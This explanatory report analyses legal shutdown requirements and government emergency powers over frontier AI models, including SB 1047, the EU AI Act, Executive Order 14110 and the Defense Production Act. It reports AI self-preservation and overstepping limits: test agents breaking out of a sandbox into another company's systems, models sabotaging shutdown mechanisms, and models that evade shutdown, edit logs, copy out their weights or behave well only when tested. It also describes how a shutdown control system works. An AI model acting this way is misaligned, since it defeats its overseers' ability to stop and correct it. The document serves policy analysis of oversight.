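# Shutdown Requirements and Government Emergency Powers over Frontier AI Models

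## What does it mean to shut down a frontier model?

Shutdown requirements legally oblige developers of the most capable AI models to keep the ability to switch those models off. Emergency powers go further by letting a government order a shutdown. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off access to two models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and two members of Congress introduced a bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) asked what such a switch would be. The question is reasonable because a frontier model usually has no single machine to unplug.

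### Where a model is and how it runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs data through the model on thousands of specialised processors and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Further training on extra data, called fine-tuning, produces modified versions of the same model. During inference, a server uses the finished weights to compute an answer to a request. Many servers can hold copies of the same weights and answer different people at the same time.

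Shutting down a model by stopping inference is reversible. The weights stay in storage and the developer can load them again, as Anthropic did when it returned Fable 5, one of its two suspended models, to worldwide service on 1 July 2026.

Shutdown is more complicated for agents. An agent is a model joined to a program that carries out what the model writes, for example by running code or moving files. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) emphasizes this division between model and program. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program with access to the email account sends it. If someone stops the model, the program may still be running with instructions it has already received. Stopping either one does not recall an email that has been sent or reverse a payment that has cleared.

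Who can stop a model depends mostly on who holds its weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users reach the model over the internet. Other models run only inside the company that made them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes models still in research, which the company keeps in sealed test environments, from models its staff use and models it offers to outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a legal power to halt only products on the market would not have covered them.

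Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running such a model at scale still takes specialised computing, which is mostly in large clusters and costs more than most people can pay. The operators of those clusters can therefore limit the model's use by refusing to run it. The same paper warns that this may not last. If people learn to run models across a loose network of separately owned machines, there may be no obvious point at which to intervene.

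### What a stop can reach, and who controls it

Shutting down a frontier model can mean anything from cutting off one customer to turning off a whole data center, which also stops everything else running there.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The model, for everyone else |
| One capability, such as help with hacking | The developer | The model's other uses |
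| All inference on a hosted model | The developer, or the compute provider that owns the servers | Agents' programs with instructions in hand; copies held elsewhere |
| A training run | The developer, or the compute provider | Models already in service |
| A data centre | The compute provider, or the electricity supplier | Copies in other data centres |

The narrowest forms of shutdown use ordinary commercial tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, describes a hosting platform that can slow a user's requests, suspend a customer, retire one version of a model and, in a catastrophe, close entirely. Four vendors offer parts of that sequence.

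Blocking a single capability takes more engineering. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers (programs that sort incoming requests) in front of the model to divert anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It gave the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5 and with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The same weights therefore had some capabilities blocked for the public but available to a selected few, which is hard to describe as either "on" or "off". Such a block also works only as well as its classifier, and someone may find a way around it.

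Stopping all of a job's inference is simpler, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a working example, a central system for halting models in the company's own research. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps. When monitoring software triggers a stop, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the server checks its permission and refuses, so the stop does not depend on the model's cooperation. The process takes up to 35 seconds because the servers check permissions through a cache. If Control Room fails, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default. OpenAI's customer-facing services use a separate system with its own way of taking a model down.

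A developer can also pause training while continuing other work. After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. An order to "shut down" a model therefore has to specify whether it means the version in service, the version in training, or both.

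Compute providers, who own or rent out the data centres, and electricity suppliers can also stop a model without the developer's help, but they may interrupt other customers' work on the same equipment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) extends the list of options to shutting down communications networks and power grids, which could itself cause deaths.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that frontier AI has no single centre of control. Each party has a means of control that the others lack. The law barely accounts for this. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none in force extends to the processors, the power supply or the servers that an agent's program runs on.

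### Capability, authority, trigger and penalty

The phrase "kill switch" conflates four things that a law has to provide separately. The first is shutdown capability, the technical means of stopping a model, which a statute may require a developer to build and maintain. The second is halting authority, the legal power to order a stop. The third is a trigger, the event or finding required before anyone may use that power. The fourth is a penalty for disobedience, which is needed to enforce the order.

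A trigger such as "an imminent risk of catastrophe" is also hard to apply because somebody has to decide that the risk exists, and the developer often knows far more about its model than any official does. Perez treats the question of whose knowledge counts as a separate element. This question matters most when the evidence comes from the model, because a model that behaves well only when tested can mislead the people who have to decide.

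The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in a shutdown capability, such as a "stop" button, so that the person overseeing the system can halt it in a safe state. But as Perez notes, no public authority has the power to press the button or order someone else to press it. The European Commission can separately require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and can fine a company that refuses, but the Act does not connect that power to the stop button.

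A developer's technical limits can also make a shutdown broader than the government ordered. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the order's basis in export-control law plausible. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Perez offers some evidence on which element tends to be missing in practice. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening involved no stop at all. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but did not happen, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. That share depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and other fabricated media as legal gaps. The more useful finding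 for frontier models is that the missing element was usually technical capability when the harm was physical or the system was an agent. In those cases, giving an official a new power does little unless somebody also builds the means to carry it out.

### Misuse, loss of control and three situations

A power to halt a model might address two broad kinds of harm. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, as when a criminal has it write code to attack a hospital's computers. The second is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

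Some experts define loss of control more narrowly. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which limits the term to cases where nobody controls the system and regaining control would be extremely expensive or impossible. That definition suits worst-case planning but is probably too strict for a shutdown law, because an official who waited until it was met would act too late. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, in which, for example, many systems interact faster than people can follow. A pre-set automatic cut-off may be enough to end an accidental case, but an adversarial system may adapt to each measure taken against it.

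For the design of a shutdown power, though, the cause of the harm matters less than what happens when someone orders a shutdown. This differs across three situations.

In the first situation, the model is compliant, meaning it runs on its developer's servers and stops when instructed to. Most misuse of hosted models is of this kind. However dangerous the user is, the developer can close the account or withdraw the model. The June 2026 order dealt with this situation. The hard questions about a compliant model are legal and political, such as who may order a shutdown, what evidence is required, and who bears the losses if the order was a mistake.

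A resisting model also runs on its developer's servers, but it acts to prevent, delay or evade shutdown. In experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. How much this matters is disputed, and the distinction between the model and the program around it is central to the dispute. A model's written refusal to stop has no effect by itself. The program around the model is conventional software, and Perez argues that conventional measures will stop it: revoking its passwords, closing its accounts and cutting its connection. This argument is strong as long as the model cannot interfere with those measures, but it weakens as the developer grants the model more permissions. An agent that can edit the software meant to halt it, or alter the logs its monitors read, is harder to stop this way than a chatbot.

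An unreachable model runs on machines that its developer does not control. The developer may have published the weights, a thief may have taken them, or the model may have copied itself out. The developer can then comply fully with a shutdown order without stopping the model. For example, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as kept by the legislative archive AGORA, limits the developer's "full shutdown" to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Any remedy for copies elsewhere has to come from whoever runs the computers they run on, assuming that somebody can find them.

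Legislators can easily write a power to halt a model that applies whatever the cause of the harm. A bill might let an official act on any AI incident that threatens mass casualties, whether a terrorist or the model itself caused it, and on its face such a power covers both misuse and loss of control. But using it still depends on a chain of steps: the official orders the company to act, the company's staff enter a command, and the servers stop running the model. Perez observes that laws have always been written to deal with resistance from people and not from machines. When Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, the scheme was devised by managers and engineers, whom prosecutors could pursue, and the cars had no part in planning it. A power can therefore be worded neutrally about the cause of harm and still rest on the assumption that the model and its servers will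 respond to commands. The central question about existing and proposed powers is whether they rest on that assumption, and how effective they would remain if it proved false.

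## What did California's SB 1047 require?

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to have the means to shut them down in place before training began. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and California's legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no company had to comply and no court interpreted its terms. The wording is still worth reading closely because legislators spent almost seven months working out which copies of a model the law could fairly make a company stop, and any shutdown law has to answer that question.

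### What developers had to build

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. The largest models of early 2024 had taken roughly a tenth as many operations, so the rules were meant for models not yet built.

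A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of every derivative the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, which would cover most agents. A developer that closed its public service but continued a training run would not have met this definition.

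Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, although a developer can change a model's behaviour for far less. A court might have closed this gap by treating a cheaply fine-tuned copy as the covered model itself. The June version of the clause had no cost condition, so the gap was probably a drafting mistake in a later amendment.

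SB 1047 required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. The duty would therefore have applied to a model still in internal testing, provided it was large enough. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face.

The legislature did not define "promptly". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, notes that developers could choose how to perform a shutdown. OpenAI's Control Room can halt a job within 35 seconds. The developer and its auditor, and ultimately a judge, would have had to decide whether a method that took several hours was also prompt enough. The bill also did not require anyone to test the shutdown against a model that was trying to prevent it.

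Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer chose those conditions itself, but another clause required it to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written" and to put senior staff in charge of compliance. For example, a company would have broken the law if it had promised in its protocol to shut down a model that tried to copy its own weights, then kept the model running after such an attempt.

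Developers would still have had a reason to choose shutdown conditions that were vague or unlikely to be met. To counter this, the bill required them to publish the protocol with limited redactions and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request. From 2026, they also had to hire an outside auditor every year. But the auditor's job was to check compliance with the law, and no official had to approve the shutdown conditions before training began.

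Unlike the June version, the final text required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This meant systems whose failure would badly damage the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The clause did not forbid a shutdown that would cause such a disruption, and it gave no rule for weighing that risk against the danger of leaving the model running. Because it applied only at the time of a shutdown, a developer had no express duty to find out beforehand which hospitals or utilities relied on its model, and this would be hard to find out during an emergency.

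### What data-centre operators had to build

SB 1047 placed a separate shutdown duty on anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines with very fast connections that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

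Unlike the developer's duty, this clause covered any model the customer was running, whoever had made it, so an operator would have needed the means to stop a stolen or openly released model on its machines. However, running a model takes much less computing than training one, so someone who rented a modest number of processors to run a stolen model would not have reached the threshold that triggered the operator's duty.

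The operator also only had to have the capability to carry out a shutdown. Earlier versions had referred to a shutdown "in the event of an emergency", but the final text dropped those words and did not specify when an operator had to act. Penalties were up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. These were small sums for businesses of this size, since a single customer training a covered model would by definition have been using more than $100 million of computing.

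### How the shutdown clause narrowed

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The shutdown clause at first came close to requiring that developers be able to shut down every copy of a model, but the final version covered only the developer's own copies.

| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 March | A covered model with all its copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices |
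| 5 June | The same, but only on machines held or controlled by the developer or a cluster operator, and with an exception for some licensed models |
| Amendments proposed for the 18 June hearing | Any of: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and the derivatives that the developer controlled |
| Final text, August | All of: the training of a covered model, and the model and derivatives that the developer controlled |

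The March entry is based on the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which called the requirement a "kill switch". As described there, a developer that published its weights could not have complied, because it cannot recall the copies and anyone who holds the weights can remove a stopping mechanism from the software around them.

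The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), reported that the clause had caused constant alarm among open-source developers. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which argued that the clause would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for uses they could neither foresee nor block. The Chamber said liability should fall on the user who meant to do harm.

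By then the bill already had an exception for models obtained under a licence that the owner had not granted case by case or negotiated separately, which describes the standard public licence under which developers usually release open weights. The Chamber called such exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient. The committee replaced them with a simpler test, whether the developer controlled the copy, and explained that a developer could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of in the model. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" that their downloads would contain no permanent kill switch.

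The objection was sound, and the amendment resolved it. A law that requires the impossible amounts to a ban on open release, and legislators who want such a ban should enact it explicitly. But the new wording left some cases unclear, because the bill never defined "controlled". The June text had expressly included computers that a developer used remotely by agreement, such as rented servers. Without those words, a court might have had to decide whether a developer controlled a copy that a cloud company was reselling.

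The amendment also removed models the developer could not reach, such as stolen copies, from the developer's shutdown duty. To prevent such cases, the bill required developers to protect the weights against theft and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to report any "escape of the model weights" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. If prevention failed, only the cluster operator could still shut the model down.

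### Who could order a shutdown

Under SB 1047, officials needed a court order to force a shutdown. The Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The court could also award damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". These remedies were broad enough to include a shutdown, but the Attorney General had to establish a violation first.

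Earlier versions of the bill explicitly let the Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text removed the express references to shutdown and deletion. It kept the condition of harm or imminent threat for the main fines on developers but not for injunctions, so in principle a judge could have intervened earlier than under the previous wording.

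The fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million. Fines of that size might persuade a company to install a shutdown system in advance, but they would be less persuasive during an emergency if the company expected to lose more business than that by shutting down.

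The court route was also weak for models in testing, because the bill's ban on running a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation". To stop a dangerous internal test, the Attorney General would have had to argue that the test was not reasonable, or that the developer had broken some other duty, such as following its own protocol. Courts can grant urgent temporary orders, but the Attorney General might not have learned of a problem until three days after the developer did, so only the developer was likely to act in time in a fast-moving incident.

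The June 2024 version of the bill would also have required a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. It would have set up a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one. The guidance would have created no new power, because the bill left the governor's existing authority unchanged. The final bill dropped both the guidance and the Division. It kept the Board of Frontier Models, which could approve regulations and guidance but could not halt anything.

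The bill did not apply to a model that a government agency trained itself, because its definition of a "person" covered only nongovernmental bodies. A developer could also disregard a requirement for a product to the extent that the requirement strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

### Did the bill cover only misuse?

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm", on which most of the developer's duties depended, covered more than the actions of terrorists and hackers. The Senate committee, however, described its central concern as the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors", and the legislature's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

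The first harm on the bill's list was mass casualties from a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, caused "by a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attacks. The word "conducting" covered a model that carried out the attack itself.

The third kind of critical harm was mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The harm counted only if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a court would not have to decide whether a model can intend anything. A final category covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

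The amendments widened the third category. The March version covered a model that "autonomously" engaged in criminal conduct, and the June version required that conduct to be a serious or violent felony. The final version covered a model that acted with only limited oversight, and it included a broader class of crimes. An earlier exemption had excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly committee worried that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law because a person could have used a knife just as easily. It narrowed the exemption to information that was publicly available elsewhere.

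The bill also required developers to report incidents in which a covered model, by acting "other than at the request of a user", demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Assembly committee described the shutdown duty as applying to "rogue models" that developers themselves controlled. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, criticized it for dealing with "machines run amok", a danger the group regarded as science fiction.

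The legislature foresaw that a model could itself commit acts that would be crimes if a person did them, so the harms SB 1047 covered were not limited to misuse. The claim that the bill was about misuse fits the shutdown clause better. That clause required no evidence that the developer's off switch would work on a model that acted this way, so a developer could have met the duty with a switch designed for a compliant model.

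### The computing threshold

All these duties applied only to "covered" models, and the test for coverage works less well now than when it was written. According to the Senate committee, Wiener justified the threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing that average performance rises predictably with training computing. He said models trained with about 10^25 operations showed warning signs but were not yet dangerous, so it was prudent to begin testing at ten times that amount. The threshold also matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI.

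This reasoning holds only while developers need roughly the same amount of computing to reach a given level of ability. Figures published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that they do not. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discussed how laboratories might agree to slow their progress. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the release also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training. SB 1047 would have fixed the threshold at that figure until January 2027, so most of the year's Claude models would have fallen outside the shutdown duty if Newsom had signed the bill.

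IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds remarks by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

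Anthropic's word "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training and called it bad news for any scheme that depends on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 operations. If that outsider's guess is right, the bill would still have covered these two models, which the US government took offline in June 2026.

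The cost condition would have been harder to fix, because only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, while a state agency could have changed the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. If 10^18 operations cost one dollar, training at 10^25 operations costs $10 million and training at 10^26 costs $100 million. At that price, lowering the computing threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommended, would have covered no additional models, because any model below 10^26 would still have cost less than $100 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early sign of the difficulty. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a statement, attributed to Anthropic, that the model was below 10^26 operations and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which would have put it below both thresholds.

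The March 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024, which could have let the bill keep up with better algorithms. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and warned that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The Senate committee agreed that the wording was unclear, since it did not settle who would choose the benchmarks. By June the bill no longer included the clause, which made its test for coverage easier to apply.

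Even the simpler test depended on information that outsiders lacked. Laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. SB 1047 required the developer to reasonably assess the cost itself.

Other measures have problems too. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A law that relied on loss alone could miss dangerous abilities that a model gains later, when it learns to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning. Direct tests of ability avoid this problem, but a developer can run them only once there is a model to test, and SB 1047 required the off switch before training. A workable law might use a low computing threshold for the duty to build a switch, which is comparatively cheap, and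 tests of ability for the heavier duties.

### The veto and the laws that followed

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

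Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown duty. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to regulate on its own if Congress did not. In a post quoted by Legal Dive, Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom's first objection looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because some general-purpose frontier models fell below the threshold in 2026 through more efficient training. His own concern had been small, specialised models. But the threshold's limited coverage is a reason to lower or replace it, and the veto left even developers of the largest models without a shutdown duty.

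A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, including deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty on cluster operators. Large developers can leave shutdown conditions out of their frameworks, but any they include are binding, because California's Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports and contains no shutdown duty.

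## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop a model?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no American statute required developers to be able to shut down their models, so a president who wanted to stop one would have had to use laws written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is an obvious candidate because both the Biden and Trump administrations have turned to it in dealing with AI companies. The Act doesn't expressly authorize the president to halt a model. Its broadest clause might support an order denying a model the computers it runs on, but no president has tried this, and the legal obstacles are considerable.

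### How the Act works

President Truman signed the Act amid concern about supplies for the Korean War. Presidents have since also used it after natural disasters and terrorist attacks, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. The Act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The power to requisition property was among those that expired. It might have offered the most direct route to a shutdown, because the government could have taken possession of the servers.

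Title I is the most coercive surviving part of the Act, and it contains two powers. The priorities power lets a federal agency place a "rated" order, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping and notes that the government does it regularly, including when it buys software. The allocation power goes further, letting the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, as far as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

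Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from the injunction and the risk of prison for individual managers.

Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* reported $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, following as much as $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. The government could perhaps use this kind of funding to help a willing company build shutdown equipment, but not to force a company to use that equipment.

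Title VII contains the Act's definitions and several separate powers, including one to collect information from industry. Its definition of "national defense" is broad. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, which criticizes how far presidents have stretched the Act, quotes the current wording, which covers military production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". An order to stop a model that was attacking hospitals or power stations would probably fit that definition, so the difficulty is finding a power to issue the order.

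### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden used only the information-gathering power in Title VII. In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, he told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described this as applying a 73-year-old national security law to a booming industry.

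Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against intruders. They had to report who owned and held a model's weights and how they secured them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe what they had done in response. Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to cover several listed dangers, including help with biological weapons and the possibility that a model could replicate itself.

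Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had.

The order left it to the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set temporary thresholds until it did. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. SB 1047 later used the same speed threshold for clusters.

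The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its technical features. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, including its weights), broad training data and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

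That final clause describes loss of control. The word "permitting" leaves some doubt about whether the model itself evades control or helps a person do so, but the clause makes most sense as a description of a model that deceives its overseers. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its public version to refuse dangerous requests. The White House had written loss of control into federal policy ten months before California's legislature passed SB 1047.

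However, the order required only disclosure. It gave no official the power to stop a training run, delay a release or require a developer to fix a model. If tests had shown that a model was deceiving its overseers, the developer could have reported the results and continued training without violating the order. Officials might have used the report to press the company or to look for a way to intervene under another law.

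The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. That September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies, and owners of the largest computing clusters, to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out training above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

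Even this use of the Act was controversial, and Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called it "overreach". The reports would have helped anyone trying to halt a model, because officials need to know who holds the weights and which data centres could run them before deciding whom to order to stop. Revoking the executive order ended the duty to supply that information but left Title VII unchanged, so a later president could try to collect the reports again.

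### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act's more coercive part. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

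Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday evening to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise either end its relationship with Anthropic and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. A senior official told Axios that the idea was to obtain the model without any safeguards. Officials were reluctant to lose Claude because it was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work.

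Hegseth did not say which title of the Act he meant. Rozenshtein infers that it was Title I, because the information-gathering power could not have forced Anthropic to supply anything. His analysis depends on what the government would have asked for.

A demand for priority access to the ordinary version of Claude would have been the easiest to defend, because the priorities power is meant to let the government buy an existing product ahead of other customers. But Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, so such access was not in dispute.

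Removing the contractual restrictions was more contentious. The government could argue that this would change only the terms of sale, since Claude's weights and abilities are the same under any contract. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation clause, which lets the president set "conditions", arguably favours the government. He cites Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, for the view that neither side was certain to win.

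Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions would have been much harder. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly authorize the government to order a company to make one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that Congress should have stated such a power plainly if it meant to grant it. The government could have replied that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. But Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices are speech and that the First Amendment protects it from having to express values it rejects, a question courts have not settled.

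Rozenshtein compares the retraining demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which is more general than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. But a court might still have hesitated to make a company build something that conflicted with its own product.

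The Defense Production Act threat never reached a judge. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described it as still pending on the Friday of the deadline. Anthropic refused the demand, and that night Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, as Business Today (2026) reported. Instead of invoking the Act, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the law behind that designation addresses the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert systems the military buys. It is a power over procurement, so Anthropic's other customers could keep using Claude.

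The Act is better suited to keeping a model running than to stopping it. The Pentagon had threatened to use it to obtain a model with fewer restrictions, not to halt one. If a developer decided that a model was dangerous and wanted to withdraw it while the military was relying on it, a rated order for continued access would be close to the ordinary use of Title I. The developer would have to persuade the Commerce Department or a court to release it from the order.

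A dispute over an oil pipeline shows how such an order might affect state law. On 13 March 2026 the Energy Department used Title I to direct the company Sable to "immediately prioritize and allocate" pipeline services for oil travelling to mainland California. Within days the pipeline was carrying oil for the first time in over a decade, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank. California sued Sable for trespassing on state property. Sable asked a federal court to declare that the order freed it from complying with state law. If courts accept that argument, a federal order to supply a model might also override a state law requiring its developer to shut it down.

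### Could the government withhold computing?

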